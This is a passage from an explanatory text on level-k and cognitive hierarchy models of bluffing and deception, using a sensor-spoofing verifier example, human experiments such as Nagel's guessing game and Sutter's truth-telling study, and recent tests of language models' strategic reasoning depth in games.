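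If both sides are fully rational and know it, the announcement makes no difference. The sender attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability, and the sender gains a/(1 + a) on average. With a = 1.4, the sender attacks Calais 42% of the time and gains 0.58 on average.

Crawford then supposes that some players on each side follow simple rules. He calls them Mortals, after Puck's line in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* about what fools mortals are. The other players are Sophisticated. They don't know which type they face, but they know how common each type is, and they play an equilibrium that takes the Mortals into account. Crawford's 2001 slides on *Lying for Strategic Advantage* set out the rules:

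| Crawford's number | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | believes, expecting sender 0 |
| 1 | lies, expecting receiver 0 | inverts, expecting sender 1 |
| 2 | tells the truth, expecting receiver 1 | believes, expecting sender 2 |
| 3 | lies, expecting receiver 2 | inverts, expecting sender 3 |
| Sophisticated | best responds to the actual mix of receivers | best responds to the actual mix of senders |

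His numbering differs from the one used for the sensor. In his scheme, a receiver responds to a sender of the same number, and a sender responds to a receiver numbered one lower. Each increase of one therefore adds a reply by each side, or two levels on the sensor ladder, so his types switch with every number while the sensor ladder switches every two levels.

Only four kinds of Mortal matter for the results: truth-tellers and liars among the senders, and believers and inverters among the receivers. All Mortal senders attack Calais, the better prize. A Mortal sender that is trying to deceive feels certain of how the receiver will react, so it picks the message it expects to leave Calais undefended. Truth-tellers therefore announce "Calais" and liars announce "Normandy".

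Because Mortals are present, a Sophisticated receiver can learn something from the message about which rule the sender follows, even though the receiver doesn't take it literally.

### When to attack the obvious place

When Sophisticated players are rare enough, a Sophisticated sender and a Sophisticated receiver can each predict what the other will do. The receiver defends Calais whatever the message. The sender can't mislead this receiver, so it chooses its message to fool the larger group of Mortal receivers, whether that is believers or inverters.

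Suppose believers are more common. The sender can announce "Normandy" and attack Calais, which gains a from each believer. Or it can announce "Calais" and attack Normandy, which gains only 1 from each believer but also gains 1 from each Sophisticated receiver, since they are defending Calais as well. The first plan is better if a times the share of believers is greater than the combined share of believers and Sophisticated receivers. That combined share is 1 minus the share of inverters, so the condition for attacking Calais is

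a × (share of believers) + (share of inverters) > 1

If inverters are more common, the two shares swap. In general, the Sophisticated sender attacks the obvious place if a·max(believers, inverters) + min(believers, inverters) exceeds 1. Otherwise it draws the defence there and attacks the other place.

For example, suppose a is 1.4 and the receivers are 40% believers, 20% inverters and 40% Sophisticated. The sum is 1.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.76, which is less than 1. Attacking Calais would gain 0.56 on average, while feinting at Calais and attacking Normandy would gain 0.80. With these receivers, the sender would attack Calais only if it were worth more than twice as much as Normandy.

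When inverters outnumber believers and the sum is below 1, the sender announces "Normandy" and attacks Normandy. The inverters defend Calais because they think the announcement is a lie. This is Kongming's trick with the fires, and it explains why a deceiver might send a true message in one story and a false one in another.

The feint at Calais is an equilibrium only if Sophisticated senders also number fewer than *a* times the truth-tellers. If they are more common, announcing "Calais" gives them away, and a Sophisticated receiver no longer always defends Calais.

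Crawford works through a case where a = 1.4, believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars are three times as common as truth-tellers. He calculates that the feint at Calais is then an equilibrium if believers make up less than 58% of receivers and Sophisticated senders less than 26% of senders. He judges these ranges plausible for people in general, but does not estimate them for the commanders of 1944. Above 58% believers, the Sophisticated sender would feint at Normandy and attack Calais. In his 2019 slides, Crawford rules out any sensible equilibrium in which a Sophisticated sender tries for the better prize, but his own inequality allows one when believers are common enough.

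### Accepting the smaller risk

In the continuing example, 60% of senders are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are Sophisticated. The condition holds because 20% is less than 1.4 × 20%, or 28%.

A Sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" knows that the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a Sophisticated sender, who will attack Normandy. Defending Normandy loses 1.4 if the attack is on Calais, for an average loss of 0.70. Defending Calais loses 1 if the attack is on Normandy, for an average loss of 0.50, so the receiver defends Calais.

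When the receiver hears "Normandy", it knows that the sender is a liar, because a Sophisticated sender would have announced "Calais". The receiver defends Calais again and loses nothing.

When a feint at Calais succeeds, the Sophisticated receiver looks as gullible as a believer, but it holds no false belief, so Crawford concludes that Sophisticated players are not fooled. Similarly, a verifier that estimates a 30% chance of spoofing is right to accept "clear" readings, even though some may be fake, because 30% is below the 39% threshold.

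The average results over all possible opponents are as follows:

| Senders | Average gain | Receivers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 0.28 | Believers | 1.04 |
| Liars | 0.56 | Inverters | 0.28 |
| Sophisticated | 0.80 | Sophisticated | 0.20 |

Here, thinking too many steps ahead works out as badly as thinking too few. A sender with Crawford's number 2 tells the truth as a double bluff and gains 0.28, the same as a sender who is simply honest. A sender with number 1, who has thought less, gains twice as much. Likewise, a receiver who works through two rounds of bluff ends up believing the message and loses 1.04, the same as the most credulous receiver, while one who stops after one round loses 0.28.

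The Sophisticated players do better because they know how common each type is. Crawford shows that in these equilibria they can identify their strategies in at most three rounds of eliminating inferior options, so they don't need especially long chains of reasoning. He also argues that people could learn the share of each type from earlier conflicts that only roughly resemble the new one. This account assumes less about what players know than a mixed equilibrium does, although they still have to get the shares about right.

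### When Sophisticated players protect the simple ones

As Sophisticated players become more common, they become worth outguessing. If 70% of senders were Sophisticated and all of them feinted at Calais, most announcements of "Calais" would precede an attack on Normandy. Sophisticated receivers would then defend Normandy, the senders would want to attack Calais instead, and the chain of replies would start again. In such cases, the only equilibrium is mixed.

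Suppose 20% of senders are liars, 10% are truth-tellers and the rest are Sophisticated, while the receivers are the same as before. The Sophisticated senders choose their messages and attacks so that 42% of attacks come at Calais after either announcement. Defending Normandy then loses 1.4 × 0.42, or about 0.58, and defending Calais loses the same. Every rule for reading the message does equally well, so believers, inverters and Sophisticated receivers all lose about 0.58 on average.

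The Sophisticated receivers do the same for the senders, adjusting their choices so that 42% of all receivers defend Normandy after either announcement. When the announcement is "Normandy", the believers, 40% of all receivers, defend Normandy, so the Sophisticated receivers defend it only about 4% of the time. When the announcement is "Calais", only the inverters, 20% of all receivers, automatically defend Normandy, so the Sophisticated receivers defend it 54% of the time. Liars, truth-tellers and Sophisticated senders then all gain 0.58, as in the ordinary game without Mortals.

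Believers benefit the most, since their loss falls from 1.04 to 0.58, although the Sophisticated players aren't trying to help them. If believers were an easy target, Sophisticated senders would exploit them more, and Sophisticated receivers would respond to that pattern until it no longer gave the senders an advantage. Inverters and Sophisticated receivers lose more than before because fewer senders are predictable. Crawford also finds intermediate equilibria in which Sophisticated senders randomize only their messages and keep a smaller advantage.

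This suggests why simple players might survive. As long as Sophisticated players do better than the rest, their numbers should grow. Once there are enough of them, all types do equally well and the growth stops, so simple and Sophisticated players can coexist. If sophistication takes effort to acquire, the growth may stop somewhat earlier.

### Where the beliefs come from

A level-4 verifier is certain that it faces a level-3 adversary, but nothing in the level-k model justifies this certainty. Crawford's Mortals have the same problem, since each is sure it faces one particular type even though the population contains several.

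It is also unclear what a level measures. Liu and Ziegler point out that a player who stops at level 2 may be unable to reason further, or may see no need to because it expects others to stop at level 1. Both explanations predict the same choice in a single game. Their predictions could differ if a verifier learned that it faced an expert forger, since it could then reason further if it had stopped because of its beliefs, but not if it had reached its limit.

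*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* makes the model's assumptions explicit by turning the levels into beliefs. Each player has a type, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and doesn't know the other player's type. Players expect type 0 to follow the anchor, and each is sure that the other's type is lower than its own. Liu and Ziegler also assume that everyone is rational, everyone believes all this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. They show that a player of type k then acts as if it reasoned at most k steps. Nothing limits its ability to reason further, but stopping is rational because it expects the other player to stop sooner.

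To recover the standard level-k model, they add the assumption that each type expects an opponent exactly one level below. They separately count the rounds of reasoning a player completes about the other's rationality and beliefs. A type-k player who completes at least k rounds does what the level-k model predicts. If the player completes fewer, the theory rules out only the actions that would be removed by eliminating dominated actions for that many rounds. An action is dominated if some other action, or a mix of actions, does better whatever the opponent does. In the sensor game, neither trusting nor inspecting is dominated, so a type-4 verifier that completes only three rounds might do either.

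Level-k predictions depend largely on the assumption that a player's opponent is exactly one level below. Liu and Ziegler drop this assumption and let players hold any belief about how the lower types are distributed. In the sensor game with the trusting anchor, a type-2 verifier may then face a type-0 adversary, which doesn't spoof, or a type-1 adversary, which does. The verifier inspects if it puts the chance of type 1 above 39%, and trusts otherwise. The theory therefore makes no definite prediction for the verifier from type 2 upwards. If the anchor may vary too, Liu and Ziegler can exclude only dominated actions, whatever the game.

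A stricter version of the theory can exclude more actions, but only in larger games. In *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026), a player above level 1 may respond to any mix of actions from lower levels except level 0. Under every anchor and at every level above 1, this restriction can rule out an action that would survive any number of rounds of eliminating dominated ones, but only when each player has at least four actions and the game has at least nine in total. Each player in the sensor game has two, so any firm prediction about it has to rest on evidence about the anchor and about how common the different levels are.

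Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) look for people whose beliefs don't fit this kind of model, including those who think their opponent can reason further than they can. Customs officers have this belief if they suspect that smugglers know a trick the officers haven't thought of. A level-k player always believes they are one step ahead of their opponent, so these officers don't belong to any level.

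## Cognitive hierarchy and how deep people and language models reason

In the level-k model, a player is certain that the opponent reasons exactly one level below them. In 2004 the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, which drops that assumption. Here, a level-k player best responds to a mix of all the lower levels, weighted by how common each is in the population. The player's only mistake is to leave out everyone who reasons at their own level or higher.

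To fix how common each level is, they used the Poisson distribution, which depends on a single number, τ (tau). The share of players at level k is

e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. The average level is τ. Each level is τ/k times as common as the level below it, so the shares shrink quickly once k is larger than τ. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted their data from many games.

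### The hierarchy for the sensor

Suppose again that a level-0 verifier trusts "clear" and a level-0 adversary does not spoof. As before, the verifier inspects if it expects adversaries to spoof more than 39% of attacks, and the adversary spoofs if it expects verifiers to accept more than a third of "clear" readings. With τ = 1.5, the levels work out as follows:

| Level | Share of players | Spoofing the verifier expects | Verifier | Trust the adversary expects | Adversary |
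|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | trusts | – | does not spoof |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | trusts | 100% | spoofs |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | inspects | 100% | spoofs |
| 3 | 13% | 72% | inspects | 69% | spoofs |
| 4 | 5% | 76% | inspects | 60% | spoofs |

All higher levels act like level 4. The 44% of verifiers at level 2 or above inspect, and adversaries at level 1 or above spoof, making up 78% of attacks. At that rate of spoofing, a verifier that trusts "clear" loses 1.66 per case on average, and one that inspects loses 1.00.

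With τ = 3, only 20% of verifiers are at levels 0 and 1, where they trust "clear", and the other 80% inspect. A level-4 adversary expects 31% of verifiers to trust "clear", which is just under a third, so it doesn't spoof, and neither does any adversary above it. Still, 60% of attacks are spoofs. Adversaries at levels 1 to 3 lose about 1 point per attack by spoofing, because they underestimate how many verifiers will inspect.

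Level-k reasoning cycles because each level responds only to the one below. In the cognitive hierarchy, each new level adds only its own share to the belief. With τ = 1.5, going from level 4 to level 5 raises the spoofing a verifier expects from 76% to 77%, and all further levels together add less than one point. The figure stays well above 39%, so a level-4 verifier keeps inspecting, whereas its level-k counterpart goes back to trusting the reading.

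The pattern takes more levels to settle when τ is larger. At τ = 5, verifiers inspect at levels 2 to 4, trust at levels 5 to 7, and inspect from level 8 on. Verifiers at levels 5 to 7 lose 1.19 per case, more than those at lower levels, because they fail to account for many of the deeper adversaries who have gone back to spoofing. When τ is below about 0.49, no verifier inspects a "clear" reading, since fewer than 39% of adversaries reason at all.

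### Three experiments

A verifier needs an estimate of τ to use this model, and most estimates come from laboratory games. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 guessing game, groups of 15 to 18 people each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to p times the group's average won a prize. If p is two thirds, nobody should guess above 67, because the average can't exceed 100. If nobody does, nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium.

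Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports that none of Nagel's subjects guessed 0 at first. Their guesses clustered near 50 × p, 50 × p² and 50 × p³, which are the choices of levels 1, 2 and 3 if level 0 averages 50. With p at two thirds, the clusters are near 33, 22 and 15, and with p at one half, near 25, 12.5 and 6. Random errors around the equilibrium would not produce clusters that move with p. More than 7,500 newspaper readers later played a version in which they had time to reflect and could ask others for help, but few gave the equilibrium answer.

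The result has held up. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the two-thirds version with 72 students at the University of Virginia. The students' first suggestions averaged 36.6, compared with 36.7 in Nagel's first round.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's 11–20 game of 2012 makes the steps easier to see. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. In their experiment, 12% chose 19, 30% chose 18 and 32% chose 17. As in the sensor game, the sequence eventually returns to its start, because nobody can undercut 11 and the best reply to it is 20. But that takes ten levels, and few people seem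 to go beyond three.

Hide-and-seek is closer to the verifier's problem, because one player wants their choices to match and the other doesn't. Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller had one player hide a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, while the other opened a single box. In equilibrium, each player picks every box a quarter of the time, but 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box. The researchers concluded that the players did little or no strategic thinking.

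Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri interpreted the same data in nearly the opposite way. They assumed that a level-0 player favours the boxes that stand out, the B and the two ends. A level-1 hider avoids those and uses the central A, so a level-2 seeker looks there. Level-2 hiders and level-3 seekers are indifferent between the central A and the B, so half of them choose the central A. Crawford and Iriberri estimated that 19% of players were at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. With those shares, their model predicts that 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers choose the central A, which is close to the real figures and explains why seekers chose it more often than hiders did.

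The average level in these estimates is about 2.5, well above 1.5. Crawford notes that levels 1 and 2 are more common in most settings, and that the share at level 4 is uncertain because those players never choose the central A. The difference between 1.5 and 2.5 would matter in the sensor example, where the deepest adversaries stop spoofing once τ passes about 2.3.

### Does a person have a level?

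The evidence that depth of reasoning is a fixed trait is weak, so a verifier who measures an adversary's depth in one setting may not be able to use the result in another. In a 2015 experiment, Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found that levels were mostly consistent within one family of similar games but not between families. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between their students' choices in the guessing game and in a version of the 11–20 game (rank correlation −0.02).

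The study also measured depth of reasoning from written messages. Before each decision, every student suggested a choice to an anonymous partner and wrote a message arguing for it. The partners shared their earnings and could influence each other only in this way, so they had a reason to explain their thinking. Research assistants then judged the lowest and highest level that fitted each message. By this measure, depth in the two games was positively correlated, at 0.26 for the lowest level and 0.27 for the highest. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from inferring levels from choices alone. However, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.096 and 0.055), and both leave most of the variation unexplained.

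How deeply people reason also changes with practice. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, 394 students played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The share of students whose play fitted only level 1 fell from 14.7% in the first repeated game to 7.6% in the last, while the share whose play fitted only level 2 rose from 20.1% to 32.7%. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1. An adversary with years of practice may therefore reason more deeply than the students on whom most estimates are based.

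### Choosing the anchor

Crawford and Iriberri's account of hide-and-seek depends on their choice of level 0. A researcher who can choose level 0 after seeing the data can fit many patterns, and Crawford accepts that this leaves room for doubt.

To test their model, Crawford and Iriberri applied it to a different game that Barry O'Neill had studied in 1987, in which two players each choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. In equilibrium, each plays the ace 20% of the time and the joker 40%. People who discussed the experiment had noticed that players chose the ace slightly too often over its 105 rounds. A model whose level 0 favours the ace and the joker couldn't explain this with any plausible mix of levels. Crawford and Iriberri guessed that the players' first choices would not show this pattern. They then obtained the data and found that they were right. Players on one side opened with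 the joker 56% of the time and those on the other side 64%, which the model could explain. This correct prediction is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the original data, although it comes from one closely related game.

Wang and colleagues looked for the anchor in the students' messages. In the guessing game, the students who reasoned strategically expected, on average, that an unreflective player would choose about 58. The eleven students whom the assistants placed at level 0 chose 50 on average. Given the spread of answers, the difference is not statistically significant.

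The level-0 anchor of 20 failed in a rearranged 11–20 game that Jacob Goeree, Philippos Louis and Jingjing Zhang introduced in 2018. Ten boxes in a row hold, from left to right, the amounts from 19 down to 11, followed by 20. A player earns the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the other player's. If level 0 takes 20, level 1 should take the 11 beside it, and only level 9 should take 19. Yet 47 of the 72 students suggested 19 or 20.

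It is unlikely that so many students reasoned to level 9, and the messages suggest a simpler explanation. Only 39% of the students at level 0 chose 20, and the rest spread over the other boxes. Against that mix, choosing 11 in the hope of a bonus earns 18.7 on average, so 19 is better even without a bonus. Because 19 is the best response to the mix, it is a level-1 choice, and 20 is the level-2 choice. Of the 47 students, 34 also mentioned wanting a safe payoff, so many may not have been trying to outguess anyone.

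The sensor example is also sensitive to assumptions about level-0 behavior. If both level-0 players act at random and τ is still 1.5, every verifier above level 0 inspects, and only level-1 adversaries always spoof. The share of verifiers that inspect rises from 44% to 89%, and the share of attacks that are spoofs falls from 78% to 45%. An estimate of τ, like a level number, therefore means little without evidence about how level-0 players behave.

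### The same choice for different reasons

Even when a choice matches a level exactly, the player may have used different reasoning. In Nagel's game with p at two thirds, a player might rule out all guesses above 67, assume that the remaining guesses average 33, and choose 22. A level-2 player also chooses 22, but does so by expecting others to guess 33 in response to an expected average of 50. Crawford reports that he and Miguel Costa-Gomes ran an experiment with games in which these two methods lead to different guesses, and that the results strongly favoured level-k.

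Asking about beliefs is another way to tell such players apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the students picked one of ten complete strategies, such as "always defect", for each repeated game. In the first and last games, they also estimated how often other students would pick each strategy, and earned more for better estimates. A student who always defects may expect others to choose at random, which is a level-1 belief, or expect them always to defect, which is a level-2 belief.

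This method has limits too. The classification has to allow for some error, but if it allows too much, many students fit both levels. The researchers chose the tolerance that assigned the most students to exactly one level, yet in the first game 34.5% still fitted both and about 31% fitted neither.

### Players who cannot predict their opponent

In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) tried to identify players who have no model of what the other side will do. They designed two games and asked 235 participants how much each game was worth to them.

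In the simple game, the opponent has one action that is best whatever the participant does, so anyone who believes the opponent is rational can predict it and earn $12. In the harder game, the opponent has four actions, and each makes sense given some belief about what the participant will do. A level-k or cognitive-hierarchy player at level 2 or above expects the opponent to choose only the second or third. Such a player expects more than $12, because one of the participant's actions pays $12 against the second and $13 against the third, and another pays $14 against the second. But the action that pays $12 or $13 pays nothing if the opponent picks its first action. A participant who thinks all four are equally likely expects $9 from it, and may well prefer the simple game.

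The participants first chose their actions, then chose between playing each game and taking various sure amounts of money. The analysis covers the 343 choices in which they had picked the right action in the simple game, which suggests that they were thinking strategically. In 55% of these, they valued the simple game at least as highly as the harder one, contrary to what the models predict. The figure was 63.5% when they valued the simple game at about $12, which suggests they were confident that the opponent was rational. Accounting for the results of other games, which tested whether people merely liked smaller or easier games, lowered the overall figure only to between 48% and 54%.

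It is less clear that these participants thought their opponent was cleverer than they were. Each faced both an undergraduate and an economics PhD student, and the PhD student would presumably seem harder to predict. Yet among the 144 participants with usable answers for both, 12.5% fitted the models only against the undergraduate, while 16% fitted them only against the PhD student. The experiment shows that many people don't predict a rational opponent the way the models assume, but it doesn't show that they think the opponent is cleverer.

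This matters less to theorists who never expected the models to cover everyone. Crawford claims that the models seem to predict half or more of the deviations from equilibrium in most games of this type. But a verifier who can't predict the adversary has a practical reason to inspect everything, because inspecting everything costs 1.00 per case whatever the adversary does.

### When replies repeat

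A guess of 22 in Nagel's game suggests level 2, but in the sensor game an inspection could come from a level-k verifier at level 2, 3, 6 or 7, and trust could come from one at level 0, 1, 4 or 5. An adversary that leaves the sensor alone may never have thought of spoofing, or it may be at level 3 and expect an inspection. As long as the verifier keeps up its checks, these two adversaries behave identically, and watching them for longer doesn't help the verifier tell them apart. If the verifier visibly relaxes its checks, the adversary that expected an inspection has a reason to start spoofing, while the other still leaves the sensor alone.

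The problem also arises without deception. Crawford describes a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for one. If only one enters, it earns more than the firm that stays out, and if both enter or both stay out, neither earns anything. If level 0 chooses at random, firms at levels 1 and 3 enter and firms at levels 2 and 4 stay out. When an entering firm meets one that stays out, they coordinate without communicating, and an observer can't tell which level each firm is at.

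Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state that a game distinguishes levels up to K if no two levels from 0 to K choose the same action. A game with two actions can therefore separate at most levels 0 and 1. The sensor game doesn't separate even these two for the verifier, which trusts at both levels.

They point out that an earlier test of language models broke this rule. In that test, two players negotiate over a pool of items, and the best reply to any claim is to claim everything left over. If a level-0 player claims three of ten books, a level-1 player claims the other seven and a level-2 player claims three again, so a model that claims three could be reasoning at level 0 or level 2.

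### Four language models

Zhang and Sarkar built four games that pass their test up to level 9 or 10, partly by changing familiar ones so that a model could not rely on published solutions:

- In the altered 11–20 game, players pick a number from 50 to 70 and earn that amount, plus 24 if it is exactly two below the other's number or 8 if it is one below.
- In the auction, both players pay their bids, which run from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12.
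- In the demand game, each player demands part of a prize of 20. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing.
- In the ring game, five players sit in a circle and pick a number from 1 to 20, which they earn. Each gets 10 more for picking three less than the left neighbour, and 3 more for picking seven more than the right neighbour.

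The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some random variation. The figures below are the share of trials in which a model made the one choice they counted as correct, when the past choices had the least random variation.

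| Game | Choices from level 0 up | Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Other three, told the level | All four, inferring the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered 11–20 | 70, 68, 66 … 50 | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 0, 1, 2 … 10 | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Demand | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 … | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Three of the models were mostly accurate when told the opponent's level, even when that opponent reasoned far more deeply than most people do. In the first three games, a model could get nearly all the answers by working out one step and repeating the same difference. This shortcut fails in the ring game, where subtracting 3 four times gives 8, but the right choice at level 4 is 18. The models' high scores in that game suggest that they were working through the levels.

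Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one level short when the opponent was at level 4 or above, though it calculated each best reply correctly. The prompts described opponents up to level 3 in words and gave the level as a number from level 4 on, so the error may have come from the change of wording rather than the extra depth. Zhang and Sarkar say their design can't separate the two.

The low scores for inferring the level come at least partly from how answers were scored, rather than from a failure to understand the opponent. The answer counted as correct is the best reply to an opponent that always makes its level's choice, but the opponent's past choices varied around it. In the auction, for example, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about two thirds of the time and otherwise usually 2 or 3. Against those bids, 2 earns 7.4 on average and 3 earns 8.1, but only 2 counts as correct. All four models were within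 one level of the correct answer in at least 77% of auction trials. In the demand game, the best reply to a level-1 opponent's actual choices is 15, but only 18 counts as correct. The models scored well in the altered 11–20 game, where the large bonus keeps the opponent's choices close together.

A similar problem affects the finding that the models reasoned several steps too deep against a non-strategic opponent. They did so only when they had to infer the opponent's level, and in that condition the level-0 opponent chose at random. In the auction, the best reply to random bids is 10, which is scored as ten levels of reasoning. But in the altered 11–20 game, the best reply to random play is 70, the level-0 choice, so reasoning deeper there would be a real mistake. Zhang and Sarkar warn that results for this opponent are not comparable between the two conditions.

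The scoring doesn't explain all of the models' errors. Against level-9 opponents, the models usually identified the opponent's choice correctly but then chose the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials. All four models did better when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about them. DeepSeek, for instance, was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others.

### Language models in repeated games

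People in repeated games tend to adjust as they learn how others behave. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models don't. He tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. When the prompt announced the last round, the largest model kept contributing as before at all but one randomness setting.

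Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level for each type of game instead of working one out from the situation. But the contributions are weak evidence about depth of reasoning. A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4 tokens, so in a single round players at every level from 1 up should contribute nothing, and the game fails Zhang and Sarkar's condition. Steady contributions could just as well reflect a trained tendency to cooperate. The results also may not apply to newer models, since Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models defected in the last round.

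In his results for the guessing game, copies of one model clustered at one or two numbers, while human guesses spread over several levels. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. Raising the randomness widened a cluster but did not create new ones, and only combining models with different settings came close to the human spread. A Poisson mix of levels may therefore poorly describe a group of adversaries that all run the same model.

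Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, examined what newer models learn from past rounds. In their main experiment, 50 GPT-5 agents decided whether to join a project at an announced price, and each gained more if others joined too. The equilibrium number of participants depends only on the current price, so the order of earlier prices should not matter. When the agents' payoffs depended strongly on one another and prices rose steadily, seeing three past rounds cut the average gap from equilibrium from 11.1 participants to 5.6. When prices jumped up and down by shrinking amounts, seeing those rounds cut the gap only from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were extending trends rather than reasoning about each other. But when payoffs were less interdependent and the jumps grew, seeing three past rounds cut the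 gap from 17.2 to 3.3, so large improvements did not always require a steady trend.

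## Overthinking: when suspicion turns an honest signal into a trap

Overthinking means crediting the other side with more steps of reasoning than it takes, and losing by it. Zhang and Sarkar reported it in language models facing random opponents, although their scoring explains part of that result. A verifier that overthinks can go wrong in three ways:

- It pays to inspect a signal that nobody has touched.
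- It inverts a true message, as Cao Cao did when he took the Huarong Road.
- It reasons past the point of suspicion and trusts a fake, like the level-4 verifier that expects the adversary to have given up spoofing.

In the running example, inspecting everything wastes 0.665 per case when nobody spoofs, while trusting "clear" loses 1.045 per case when the adversary spoofs every attack. Only the "clear" readings matter for this comparison, and they make up 865 of 1,000 cases without spoofing and 955 with it. The loss per "clear" reading is therefore about 0.77 from needless inspection and about 1.09 from misplaced trust.

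These two losses are close, even though accepting an attack loses twenty times as many points as an inspection. Inspecting an honest sensor wastes points on nearly every reading, but even if every attack produces a fake "clear" reading, only about one "clear" reading in ten hides an attack. If attacks made up 5% of cases instead of 10%, needless inspection would lose 0.89 points per "clear" reading and misplaced trust only 0.05. A verifier that considers only the 20 points it might lose will inspect too often.

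Inverting a message is a cruder mistake because it involves no checking, while an inspection reveals the truth no matter who was right about the adversary. For the sensor, the nearest equivalent to inverting would be to accept the alarms and inspect the "clear" readings. With an honest sensor, that would cost 2.665 per case, compared with 2.00 for accepting every reading without inspection.

### Telling the truth in order to be disbelieved

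A sender who expects the receiver to believe the opposite of a message can deceive by telling the truth. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, tested how often people try this. The sender knew what two options, A and B, would pay each player. A always paid the receiver more, but B paid the sender 1 euro more in two versions of the game and 10 euros more in the third. The sender told the receiver that one of the options would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose without knowing any of the payoffs. Each of the 285 pairs played once.

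Just over half of the messages were true. But about half of the truthful senders said they expected the receiver to pick B. Sutter argues that these people were trying to deceive. A sender might instead tell the truth on principle and expect not to be believed, or might think the receiver would ignore the message.

Sutter ran the game again with teams of two or three people and filmed the sender teams' discussions. Of the 68 sender teams, 37 told the truth while expecting the receiver team to pick B. In 34 of those 37, someone argued that the truth would earn more because the other team would not believe it. The other three wanted to avoid lying. Some teams noticed that the reasoning could go on forever, but all of those teams still told the truth.

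| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| True messages | 54% | 76% |
| Senders who told the truth expecting disbelief | 28% | 54% |
| Senders who expected the receiver to follow the message | 70% | 44% |
| Receivers who followed the message | 72% | 59% |
| Receivers who trusted a lie | 33% | 14% |
| Receivers who doubted the truth | 15% | 31% |

The last two rows assume that receivers followed true and false messages equally often, since they couldn't tell them apart. On that assumption, individual receivers made about twice as many mistakes by trusting as by doubting, mostly because they trusted much more often. A receiver who doubted was slightly more likely to be wrong than one who trusted, because slightly more than half of the messages were true.

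For teams, the pattern is reversed. If the receiver teams had believed every message, they would have picked the better option 76% of the time. Because they doubted some messages, they picked it only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The sample is small, but this is a clear case of receivers reasoning themselves into an error that naive receivers would not have made.

The senders overthought too. In the version with 10 euros at stake, 74% of individual receivers followed the message, so a lie earned the sender 12.40 euros on average and the truth earned 7.60. In that version, 32% of senders told the truth in the hope of being disbelieved. They expected too much suspicion and gave up an average of 4.80 euros each. If the levels start from honest senders and credulous receivers, these senders were reasoning at level 3, while most receivers believed the message.

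### Trusting a sender with a known bias

Sutter's receivers had some excuse for trusting, because nobody told them that the sender's interests differed from theirs. In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), receivers knew exactly what the sender wanted. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to the receiver, who then picked a number. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most when the receiver's pick equaled the secret number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which changed from round to round.

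With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver always picks 3. The senders were more honest than that, and their messages had a correlation of 0.34 with the secret number, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Given how the senders behaved, the receivers' best reply was to pick 2 after any message from 1 to 4, and 3 after a 5. Instead, the receivers followed the messages much more closely, and their picks had a correlation of 0.58 with the messages. They averaged 80.6 points, slightly less than the 80.8 they could have expected from ignoring every message and picking 3, so their excess trust cancelled out whatever they might have gained from the senders' partial honesty.

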